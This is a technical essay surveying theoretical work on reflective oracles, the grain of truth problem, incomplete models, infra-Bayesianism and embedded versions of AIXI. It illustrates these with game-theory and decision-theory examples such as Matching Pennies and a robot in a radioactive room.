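This result seems to clash with the economist John Nachbar's theorem that no set of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. Players must be able to learn to predict each other, the set must survive simple changes such as relabelling the moves, and every player must have a nearly best response available in the set. The fourth property, purity, requires that for every randomised strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomised strategy makes with at least some fixed probability.

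Wyeth and colleagues explain that the reflective class lacks purity. One strategy works through a list of all the machines. In round t, it queries the oracle about the t-th machine's next move and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it makes a move that the querying strategy never makes. The oracle's randomness, which prevents contradictions about liar machines, therefore also lets the class escape Nachbar's theorem.

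### Players who know the game, and players who don't

Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies immediately to Bayesian players with a reflective oracle. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, conceded that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved this fully correctly, and they supplied a proof. They also dropped the 2016 paper's condition that all the players must know the others are Bayesian.

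In the corrected theorem, each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move, but initially knows nothing about the others' strategies except that they belong to the reflective class. For any ε > 0, after some time the players behave almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

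This is surprising, because a Bayesian has no reason to randomise for its own sake. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who has often seen an opponent choose rock will choose paper. The equilibrium appears only because the opponent is learning too. If there are several equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which one appears.

The result depends on the players knowing the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesians play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules, or even that there is an opponent. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first player therefore wins two rounds in three. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

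Neither player changes its routine, because each began with a strong belief that any departure from it leads to zero reward forever. Leike and colleagues call this a dogmatic prior. If a player assigns probability h to that outcome, it expects at most 1 − h per round from departing. The matching player, who earns 2/3, stays with its routine if h is above 1/3, and the other player stays if h is above 2/3. Since they never depart, they never see evidence against this belief.

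Both players in this example have a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment is among their hypotheses with positive probability. Their forecasts of what they will actually see also become accurate. Realizability therefore doesn't guarantee good action.

Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a long stretch as though it were true, and then picks again. An agent that gives ruin a probability of 90 per cent will still act on some other hypothesis about one time in ten, and will discover that departing is safe. If all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for any ε the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The theorem covers every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the players can start out unaware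 of one another.

Wyeth and colleagues also restrict the prior. The theorem requires weights that add up to exactly 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute. Solomonoff's simplicity weights add up to less than 1, so an agent that tried to sample from them might never get a hypothesis.

The theorem's standard of success is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best possible play from its present position. If the belief in ruin is true, a Thompson sampler will eventually test it and earn nothing from then on, yet still count as playing optimally because no action could help it any more. The cautious Bayesian would have been right to avoid the test. An agent that can't start over has reason to want an approach between these two.

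### The objection

These theorems assume that a machine with the players' own oracle could generate the game and all the strategies. The game doesn't have to use the oracle, so every ordinary computable game qualifies. But an opponent with a different oracle may not qualify. Any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so the opponent could behave in ways that none of the player's hypotheses describes.

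In MIRI's essay on world-models, Demski and Garrabrant call the reflective oracle "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem. AIXI lacks a grain of truth because it is more powerful than any environment it considers. The reflective construction fixes this by giving the agent an oracle and admitting every environment that the oracle can handle. The objection is that this meets realizability by enlarging the agent until the world is among its hypotheses.

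An embedded agent can't include the true world among its hypotheses, because it is smaller than that world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, since the physical world involves far more computation than the agent does. If they are right, every complete hypothesis that a real agent considers is false. The grain of truth theorems show that equal agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, which people had doubted, but the theorems don't apply to an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong.

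### What a Bayesian keeps when every hypothesis is wrong

Such an agent still has one guarantee, which limits how much worse it can predict than any of its hypotheses. If it gives a hypothesis h a prior probability π(h), its own probability for any sequence of data is at least π(h) times the probability under h. A forecast's log loss is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what happened. Whatever produced the data, and however much there is, the agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log 1/π(h). For a prior of 1/1,024, this limit is 10 bits.

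AIXI's predictor does nearly as well as the best computable predictor, even in a world that no program describes. In its essay, MIRI therefore rejects the common remark that AIXI assumes a computable world.

But the bound covers only the total score. The essay lists what can go wrong without realizability: the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and it can misjudge averages, hidden quantities and what causes what.

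A coin can produce some of these failures. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.6 or 0.4, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ahead by 12 tosses, the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of 0.6, and when tails are ahead by 12, it is equally sure of 0.4. With a fair coin, both leads recur endlessly, so the agent keeps switching between near-certainty of 0.6 and near-certainty of 0.4. While it is nearly certain of 0.6, it forecasts heads at almost 60 per cent but sees heads about half the time. Throughout, it stays within one bit of both hypotheses, as guaranteed.

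For actions the position is worse. According to the essay, every known proof that AIXI acts well assumes realizability.

### Learning a rule without learning the world

Damini Kusum's theorems of August 2026 relax the assumption for prediction. They use an idea from *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), which defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations. Such a model constrains some features of the data and leaves the rest open. For example, the rule "each even-numbered bit repeats the one before" lets the odd bits come from anywhere, including a person, an enemy or a machine with a stronger oracle.

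Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed this in 2011 with a sequence that obeys the rule but whose odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor assigns the right bit a probability well below 1.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that the failure has a narrow cause. Some of the predictor's programs stop printing, so it reserves some probability for there being no next bit. If we rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1, the forecasts at even positions do converge to the right answer.

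The rescaled predictor's probabilities can converge very slowly, though. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the probabilities it gives to the wrong bit can add up to infinity. In their example, someone learns each day whether the sun has risen and also receives an unrelated bit from a black box. For certain uncomputable sequences of extra bits, the person's fear that the sun won't rise tomorrow shrinks towards zero, but the person stays convinced that one day it will fail to rise. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov's upper bound on it roughly quadruples with every bit added to the program for the rule. They don't know whether a much smaller bound holds.

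Kusum's proof shows that the reflective predictor does better because its hypotheses include a hybrid that copies the predictor's own forecast at every odd position and is certain of a repeat at every even one. The hybrid is included because a machine with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, and therefore the hybrid's. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such hybrid among its hypotheses, because no program can compute its forecasts.

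The bounded-loss guarantee now applies to the hybrid, no matter how the odd bits are generated. The predictor can fall at most K + C bits behind the hybrid, where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the programming language. The two make identical forecasts at odd positions, so any loss relative to the hybrid comes from even positions.

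Kusum's main theorem extends this to rules that involve chance. An incomplete model now consists of two computable functions, which give a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1, for every possible history. Where the model leaves a bit open, the limits are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, or zero if the forecast is inside it. Then for every probability distribution that respects the limits,

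2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value under that distribution and K is the length of the shortest program for the two limits. It follows that the distance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The hybrid in this proof moves each forecast to the nearest point of the permitted interval. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor forecasts 0.5, the hybrid forecasts 0.6. When the true probability is 0.6, the hybrid's expected log loss is about 0.0201 lower than the predictor's, and the advantage is larger when the true probability is higher. In general, an error of size d gives the hybrid an expected advantage of at least 2d², and these advantages can't add up to more than (K + C) ln 2.

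If K + C is 100 bits, the total allowance is about 69.3. Each error above 0.1 uses at least 0.02 of it, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466, however long the sequence is.

For a deterministic rule, such as the one about even bits, the same argument gives a stronger result. Each time the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 0.1, it uses up at least 0.105 of the allowance, so this can happen at most 657 times on any sequence that obeys the rule. The probabilities it gives to wrong bits add up to at most 69.3, whereas for the rescaled ordinary predictor they can add up to infinity. Someone using the reflective predictor to forecast sunrises would therefore eventually become confident that the sun will go on rising forever, whatever came out of the black box.

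Kusum also proves a version for events that span several steps, such as at least one of the next ten bits being a 1. The bound then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

These theorems answer much of the objection. The world no longer has to be among the hypotheses, as long as it obeys some computable rule, and that rule may specify only an interval. But three thousand errors is a lot, and they can come at any time, so the bound sets no time by which the predictor will have learned the rule. The agent is also no smaller, because the proof requires the predictor to compute its own forecasts, which takes the oracle.

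### Calibration on every sequence

The same technique removes another item from MIRI's list. Suppose that when the reflective predictor gives a 1 a probability close to 0.7, only 60 per cent of the bits turn out to be 1s. A hybrid that lowered these forecasts slightly would build a lead over the predictor that grew steadily and without limit. The hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so its lead can't grow without limit. In any range of forecasts that the predictor keeps using, the average forecast and the actual proportion of 1s must therefore draw together.

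Kusum proves this for every infinite sequence, including one that an adversary chooses bit by bit after seeing each forecast. The guarantee did not cover the agent with two hypotheses about a fair coin, because neither hypothesis was a corrected version of the agent's own forecasts. Logical inductors have a comparable guarantee when they learn each outcome before the next forecast, as a predictor of bits always does.

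The one technical condition is that forecasts must count for gradually less as they get closer to the edge of a range. A machine can compute a forecast only to finite precision, so it can't always determine which side of an edge the forecast is on.

Kusum's last theorem shows that, for at least one optimal predictor, one could recover the entire reflective class from the predictor's forecasts alone. Kusum constructs this predictor by modifying the original so that its forecasts after certain histories encode the forecasts of every other hypothesis. If a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.6, the modified predictor gives 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.53, after the matching history, and one can calculate the 0.6 from that. No two of these histories occur in the same sequence, so at most one forecast changes along any actual sequence, and the predictor remains optimal. Whether the original predictor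 also has this property is an open question.

The bounds apply only to forecasts about the sequence that actually occurs, but an agent that chooses between actions also needs to forecast what would follow the ones it rejects. For example, the two dogmatic players' forecasts about the rounds they play become accurate, but they keep losing rounds they could have won.

### Planning for the worst case

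Vanessa Kosoy's own method for choosing actions with incomplete models uses a 2017 forecaster instead of a reflective oracle. The forecaster is a market similar to the one in logical induction. Each incomplete model has gamblers who bet against any prices outside the set that model allows, and the market sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group make no profit. Kosoy proves that, for a countable list of models, the forecasts converge to every model that is true of the data. Kusum's theorem covers a narrower kind of model, but it applies to a Solomonoff-style predictor and bounds its errors.

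In 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel extended the idea to decisions in a theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a plain account of it. The theory separates ordinary uncertainty, to which the agent can attach probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, to which it can't. A hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable member, and picks the policy with the highest value.

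In Matching Pennies, such an agent doesn't need to predict its opponent. It tosses a coin, as the agents with a reflective oracle do, because a coin toss wins half the time against any opponent, whereas a predictable move could lose every time.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans, so the theory needs a special rule for learning. Suppose an agent earns 1 if a lamp stays dark. If the lamp lights, the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if a hidden ball is red. The agent considers two possibilities. If the lamp is faulty, it lights with probability 0.2 and the ball is never red. If the lamp is sound, it always lights and the ball is red with probability 0.5.

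| Plan if the lamp lights | Value if the lamp is faulty | Value if the lamp is sound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the sure 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The better plan is to bet. Suppose the lamp then lights. If the agent updated each distribution in the usual way, the bet would be worth 0 with a faulty lamp and 0.5 with a sound one, so the bet's worst case would be 0. The agent would abandon its plan and take the 0.4, even though the plan had already allowed for the lamp lighting.

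The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by recording what the agent would have earned in the branches it can now rule out. For the faulty lamp, it adds the 0.8 from the dark branch to the value of every option and gives the lit branch its original weight of 0.2. The values in the table then stay the same, and the agent bets. If every set contains a single distribution, the rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

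Aryal and colleagues showed that the theory can be run, at least on toy problems, by building the first small working agent of this kind. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case losses were lower than those of standard learning agents. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. The agent took only the closed box, the choice that earns the million.

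There are theorems for harder problems. Appel and Kosoy consider an agent with a list of incomplete models, each of which gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every action. A model allows any distribution in its set, and the choice can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The agent's regret is the gap between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known a true model from the start. One model on the list must still be true, but only in the sense that the actual distribution is always in the set that model gives for the agent's action.

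Their algorithm gets its forecasts from another betting market, with one gambler for each model and an extra one who is a pessimist. The pessimist is needed because forecasts can agree with a true model and still be too optimistic. Suppose a true model implies that an action yields at least 0.7, and the action actually yields 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model, so the model's gambler has no reason to bet against it, but the pessimist does, and this lowers the forecast.

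In one setting, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. Appel and Kosoy prove that its total regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on regret per episode falls to about a tenth. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so it would fall only to about a fifth.

But the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms and scale rewards the same way, it becomes the better bound only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 50 million for ten states and five actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could match it.

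The setting also avoids the problem that trapped the dogmatic players, because each episode begins again from the same starting state. The agent can therefore try everything without making a permanent mistake, which an embedded agent cannot do because it never gets to start over.

Planning for the worst case can also lead to poor results when both players would gain by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who treats the other as wholly unpredictable hunts hare, because the other might never join a stag hunt and hunting stag alone yields nothing. If some true model implied that the other hunter usually hunts stag, low regret would require the first hunter to do better than it would by hunting hare. But if two such hunters both start with hare, no such model is true for either of them, and both can hunt hare forever without any regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense.

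## From 2018: an agent as powerful as the world that contains it

Real agents have to use incomplete hypotheses because they are smaller than the world they live in. In its 2018 essay on world-models, MIRI complained that AIXI can define rationality only by "constructing an agent much, much bigger than the environment" it has to learn about. Only a weaker version of this complaint applies to reflective oracles.

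In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) place AIXI at a higher level of uncomputability than the environments it considers, and reflective AIXI at the same level as its environments. But a person or a robot is much less powerful than the world around it.

Fallenstein and colleagues made the two equal by strengthening the world as well as the agent. They suggest picturing the agent inside a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow one local rule) "whose laws are specified in terms of the oracle". The oracle is then part of that world's physics, and any patch of cells can consult it, but nothing like it has been found in our own physics.

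The complaint that such theories ignore real limits is older than reflective oracles. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, wrote that neither Solomonoff's nor Hutter's work was a practical theory of AI, because neither accounted for real-world constraints. In their own most extreme proposal, the agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its universe. In its essay, MIRI objects that this approach still judges the agent from outside, through a super-intelligent designer who chooses what to put into the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the proposal assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

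### Description, memory and computing power

"Smaller" can mean several things here, and the oracle model handles them differently. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an infinite grid of live and dead cells, is a convenient example. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The game can simulate any computer, so a patch of its cells could in principle be an agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use it in *The World Is Bigger!* to illustrate the kind of world in which they study embedded agents.

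The rule takes one sentence to state, although it governs infinitely many cells. If the starting pattern is also simple, an agent made of those cells could store a complete description of its world with plenty of room left over.

An embedded agent can hold an exact description of the world that contains it, though MIRI's essay seems to deny this when it remarks that an agent can't fit inside its own head. A reader commented under the essay that an embedded agent might be able to hold an exact model, and was right as far as descriptions go. Suppose an agent's program is 6,000 characters long, and 5,000 of those describe the rest of the world, with a gap where the agent belongs. The other 1,000 are a routine that prints the description and fills the gap with the program's own text, which is possible by the recursion theorem that lets two players know each other's code. The full text of the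 world is 11,000 characters, and the 6,000-character agent can print all of it. An agent's program can even be longer than the shortest description of the whole world, because one can write the same agent in many ways.

MIRI's essay concedes as much further on. The difficulty lies in working out what the model implies.

Memory is a stricter limit. An agent made of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, while a region of 10,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Many different states of the region must therefore leave the agent in the same state, and self-reference cannot help it tell them apart. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an embedded agent's internal state limits what it can do. A designer can always build a larger agent, but the world will still have more capacity. They conclude that such an agent should never stop learning, since it may not have room to store a final answer and does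 better by tracking its current surroundings.

Computing power is the limit that matters most for prediction. A cell's state one step from now depends on a square of 9 cells, and two steps from now on a square of 25. A thousand steps from now, it depends on about four million cells, and computing it one cell at a time takes about 1.3 billion updates. The world does all of this in a thousand steps because every cell updates at once. An agent occupying a small patch can't keep up unless it finds a shortcut. If the square contains the agent, the agent also has to predict its own computation, and it can't get ahead of itself by simulating itself step by step. Taylor's count of steps, which made an agent 2ˡ times too big for its own hypotheses, concerns "smaller" in the sense of computing power.

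Another reader of the essay asked why an agent couldn't use a low-resolution model of itself, as people seem to do when they imagine how a conversation will go. Someone replied that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which brings back logical uncertainty.

An agent with a reflective oracle has unlimited memory and gets each answer in a single step, so it avoids both limits that make embedded prediction hard. Description length is still limited, but that was never much of an obstacle.

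### Whether an embedded agent has to be a limited one

Within days of the essay's appearance, people on the forum LessWrong argued about whether this is a failure to model embeddedness or only a decision to leave out something else. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), the user nostalgebraist argued that a family of ideal theories is useless to any agent that anyone could build.

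Each of these theories starts with a set of practical strategies and defines the ideal as a search over the whole set. That search takes too much computation to belong to the set. Solomonoff induction searches all computable predictors but isn't computable, and logical induction searches all fast traders but isn't fast. Any agent that someone builds is one member of the set, so every good idea that can run is already inside some member. The theory can add only the benefit of searching, which no buildable agent can have. nostalgebraist compares this to the rule "consult all possible chess players, then weight their moves by past performance". A strong player's moves may resemble the rule's, but the player isn't following it, even approximately.

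A commenter replied that the argument was about resource limits, not embeddedness, because AIXI-like agents can be embedded in uncomputable worlds. The commenter pointed to the work on reflective oracles, which nostalgebraist had thought was only about game theory. That work answers part of the argument. nostalgebraist had wondered whether the gap between the search and the set it searches might close at some higher level, and it does close with a reflective oracle, because the ideal predictor is then one of the predictors it searches.

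But nostalgebraist then noticed that MIRI's essay uses the word "embedded" more narrowly than the commenter did. The essay describes embedded agents as non-Bayesian and in need of "resource-limited" updates, whereas reflective AIXI is Bayesian and has no resource limits. nostalgebraist suggested that "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" could mean a theory for agents "equally powerful to" the world that contains them or for agents "of arbitrarily low power". Reflective AIXI provides a theory of the first kind, which explains why reflective AIXI is well designed but can't be used to tell whether a real robot is.

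This distinction settles most of the dispute. Reflective AIXI is part of its world and made of the same stuff, but it isn't smaller than its world in any way that limits it. Calling it embedded is fine as long as people don't apply its theorems to robots.

### Wyeth's case for studying unlimited agents

In July 2025 Wyeth defended research on embedded agents with unlimited computing power. He thinks MIRI's researchers set a very high standard, since a full theory of embedded agents with limited computing power would have to describe something like the best possible program for a given machine, and even an approximate solution would more or less solve artificial intelligence. He therefore asks how an embedded agent should act if its computing power is unlimited, which he hopes is an easier question.

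He admits that this might turn out to be a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too. He has also given up hope that AIXI can explain much about limited reasoning, since AIXI would never need a calculator or scratch paper. But he argues that some problems of embeddedness have little to do with computing power. For instance, a faster processor would not protect an agent whose code the environment can damage.

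That seems right, and it is close to Fallenstein and colleagues' aim for the model in 2015, which was to separate the effects of limited computation from those of being inside the world. The test is then how well the model handles the problems that remain when computation is unlimited.

### An action channel put in by hand

On one of those problems the 2015 agents do badly, because somebody has to tell them what their actions would do. Fallenstein and colleagues write W_A(a) for the program that gives the agent the outcome of each action a. They require that

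W() = W_A(A()),

where W is the real world and A is the agent. So W_A has to be right about the action the agent actually takes, but the equation places no condition on the others.

Suppose that in the world where action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, a careless designer supplies W_A(0) = $1 and W_A(1) = $15. The agent compares $1 with $15 and takes action 1. It receives $15, which equals W_A(1), so the equation holds. The mistake about action 0 costs the agent $5 and is never exposed, because the agent never takes action 0.

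Fallenstein and colleagues avoid such mistakes by imagining that someone swaps only the output signal of the agent's decision-making component. This requires a designer who knows where that component is in the world. Lewandowski and colleagues say a patch of cells has a clean boundary if every outside cell that can affect its interior within a given number of steps is one of its inputs. In the Game of Life, those inputs are the whole ring of cells around the interior. A physical robot would fail this test whenever heat or radiation reached its circuits other than through its inputs.

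Replacing one signal also leaves any copies of the agent unchanged. An agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself therefore treats the copy's move as fixed and defects.

### Treating one's own actions as data

The obvious way to do without a channel is for the agent to apply Solomonoff induction to the entire record, including its own actions, and judge each action by what it predicts will follow. Wyeth had once thought this solved the problem. When he looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, he found none, so he and Hutter examined this variant, which they call joint AIXI.

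Wyeth and Hutter test it on a very simple world, which returns whatever bit the agent outputs in each round. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and has this world among its hypotheses, so it learns the pattern whatever it does. Joint AIXI may fail to learn it. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the world's correct replies falls to zero. The proof takes the sequence in which Solomonoff induction fails to learn that every even bit repeats the one before, and treats the odd bits as actions.

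Rescaling the forecasts helps here too. The rescaled predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions an adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it also learns environments that involve chance.

These results are weaker than the usual claim that AIXI fails when embedded. They concern actions chosen by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. The paper does establish why guarantees are hard to get. The agent's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes the record it produces.

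A reflective oracle removes that obstacle, since a machine with the oracle can compute both the forecasts and the choices based on them. Wyeth's 2025 agent is joint AIXI with this change and one other. For each available action a, it estimates the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, given the history h and the supposition that it now does a:

Q(a, h) = E[future reward | h, a].

It then takes the action with the highest value. Ordinary AIXI assumes that it will carry out the later actions it plans, but Wyeth's agent plans only its current action and predicts its later ones from the record, as it predicts everything else.

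A team at Google independently arrived at much the same idea. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents conditioning on an action as a substitute for logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if a deterministic program had returned something else. No one has a satisfactory mathematical account of logical counterfactuals. The Google agent doesn't need one, because it is unsure which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it takes that action, and similar agents may do the same in those universes.

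Suppose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability c, its expected payoff is 2c from cooperating and 3 − 2c from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 3/4.

A preference for short programs encourages such beliefs. If the agent and the rest of its universe each take 1,000 bits to describe but share a 900-bit routine, together they take about 1,100 bits instead of 2,000. This raises the weight of the combination by a factor of roughly 2⁹⁰⁰. The Google team proves that this kind of similarity can be arbitrarily large.

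Conditioning has its own difficulty with actions the agent is almost sure not to take. Wyeth asks what would happen if his agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its next move. The agent would never have to divide by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history some probability. But its estimate for any other move would depend on whichever odd hypotheses still allowed that move. He leaves this case open. The danger is similar to the ones posed by the choice between $5 and $10 and by the false entry in W_A.

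The Google team shows that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some prior makes an embedded agent stick to that policy. The dogmatic players of Matching Pennies expected to be punished for departing from their routine. An embedded agent can also avoid departing from its policy because it would take the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

### The robot in the radioactive room

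Predicting its own actions is most useful to an agent when they don't always go as planned. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave.

Suppose cleaning such a room is worth 10, but six times in ten the robot drives into a wall instead, which is worth −20. AIXI can learn that hitting the wall is bad, and it concludes that it should go in and not hit the wall. It therefore values entering at 10 and goes back every time. Wyeth's agent sees from the record that robots in that room, itself included, tend to hit the wall, so it values entering at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 and stays out.

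Wyeth prefers this to Soares's example of the heat-sensitive box of prizes. He argues that an approximation to AIXI that controlled which computations it ran would learn that some of them are followed by heat. Overheating that changes what the agent does is the harder case, because AIXI plans its decisions and never predicts them.

Wyeth's agent learns to predict corrupted actions correctly if machines with the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy and the process that corrupts its actions. If the corruption also leaves every action at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates become correct for all its actions, including those it would rather avoid. But if the corruption always swaps "left" and "right", the agent keeps selecting "left" when it wants to go left. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he sees a decision theory's job as telling an agent which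 action to want. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, which recalculates the action it intended at each past step, handles swapped controls.

This improves on the 2015 agents, which could represent influences on themselves only through the function from action to outcome. It also supports Wyeth's claim that one can study some problems of embeddedness without limiting computation.

### Sink or swim

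The same feature makes the agent distrust itself when it shouldn't, as with the swimmer and the two islands. Suppose reaching the far island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If Wyeth's agent thinks it will sink with probability q once in the water, it values jumping at 1 − q. With q = 0.6, jumping is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays on the shore.

Self-AIXI, a 2023 design by Elliot Catt and colleagues that also predicts its own actions, comes with an assumption that excludes such cases. The assumption amounts to the agent knowing what it would do in situations it has never been in. Wyeth complains that this practically assumes the conclusion.

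He tried to replace it with a more transparent result, the theorem he has since marked as broken. According to the theorem, in a deterministic environment, for any ε there is a δ such that an agent would come within ε of the best possible reward if it assigned probability at least 1 − δ to the truth about its environment and its own policy.

The islands example shows the problem with this. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of the truth, which includes the fact that it will stay on the shore. To work out what jumping is worth, it has to suppose that it jumps, which rules out the true hypothesis and leaves only those that made up the other 0.1 per cent. If it jumps and sinks in those hypotheses, jumping looks worthless. So it stays on the shore, as it expected, and earns 0.5 when it could have earned 1, and it would do the same if it were 99.9999 per cent sure.

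Wyeth traced the error to a lemma that expands the value of an action into a chain of best later choices. The expansion can fail for actions the agent never takes. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

He also sees a trade-off that may be unavoidable. An agent that plans its later moves and trusts itself to make them will swim to the far island, but it will also keep driving into the radioactive room. An agent that instead learns how it behaves from its past actions will avoid the room, but may never enter the water. People seem able to make the swim and avoid the room, perhaps because they have reasons to trust themselves in the water that don't apply to the room. Both agents can represent such reasons only as weights in their priors, and Wyeth calls adjusting those weights clumsy.

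### What equal power leaves out

Wyeth thinks reflective oracles are a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. This is a fair estimate. The model covers much of game theory, but it excludes anyone who has to deal with a more capable agent, such as the chess beginner.

The model is also of little use for studying self-improvement. A real agent might rewrite its code to think faster, or buy a better computer. Reflective AIXI has no computational limits, so it gains nothing from either. Wyeth and Hutter call this lack of limits a serious weakness because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. The Google team's list of unsolved problems includes how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals.

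People disagree about whether a theory of limited agents could fill these gaps. In a discussion under *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026), Wyeth said he didn't expect a very clean theory for such agents. Another participant replied that a correct theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are lifted, much as new theories in physics include the old ones as special cases. Wyeth answered that a clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition doesn't show such a theory exists.

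Reflective oracles could still be useful as the end point that such a theory has to reach. But Wyeth himself pointed out in his 2025 post that the result of lifting the limits may depend on how fast the agent's computing power grows compared with its world's. If both grow without end but the world always has a thousand times as much, a model in which each can fully predict the other may not be the right end point.

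## After 2016: other replacements for the oracle

Without an oracle, an agent with limited time has to settle for something like the best guess a fast program can make. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives one possible definition of "best" in this setting.

### The best guess a fast program can make

Kosoy begins with an example in which you see the number 7614829 on a passing car's plate, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that it is composite. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one number in sixteen of this size is prime, and you can check that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling out those factors multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which brings it to about 24 per cent. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22.) At those odds the bet is worth taking. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but the estimate was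 good for someone without time to factor it.

To say what makes such an estimate good, Kosoy looks at whole families of questions. Each level of difficulty k has its own probability distribution over questions, and each question x has a correct answer f(x), which is 0 or 1. An estimator P is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. It is optimal if, for every other program Q with this kind of time limit,

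E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions at level k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. The squared error suits this purpose because someone who thinks the chance is 24 per cent expects the smallest error from answering 0.24.

If half the answers are 1 and no fast program can find any pattern in them, always answering 1/2 gives an average error of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 at random gives 0.5. If a fast program could identify the right answer to a tenth of the questions, it could answer those exactly and say 1/2 to the rest, for an average error of 0.225, and the constant 1/2 would no longer be optimal. Kosoy proves that questions without any such pattern exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption that modern encryption also relies on.

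These estimates behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions, about 70 per cent of the questions with estimates near 0.7 have the answer 1. The estimates for two mutually exclusive events can be added to estimate the probability that either occurs. The difference between two optimal estimators for the same problem becomes small on average, whereas two reflective oracles can disagree completely.

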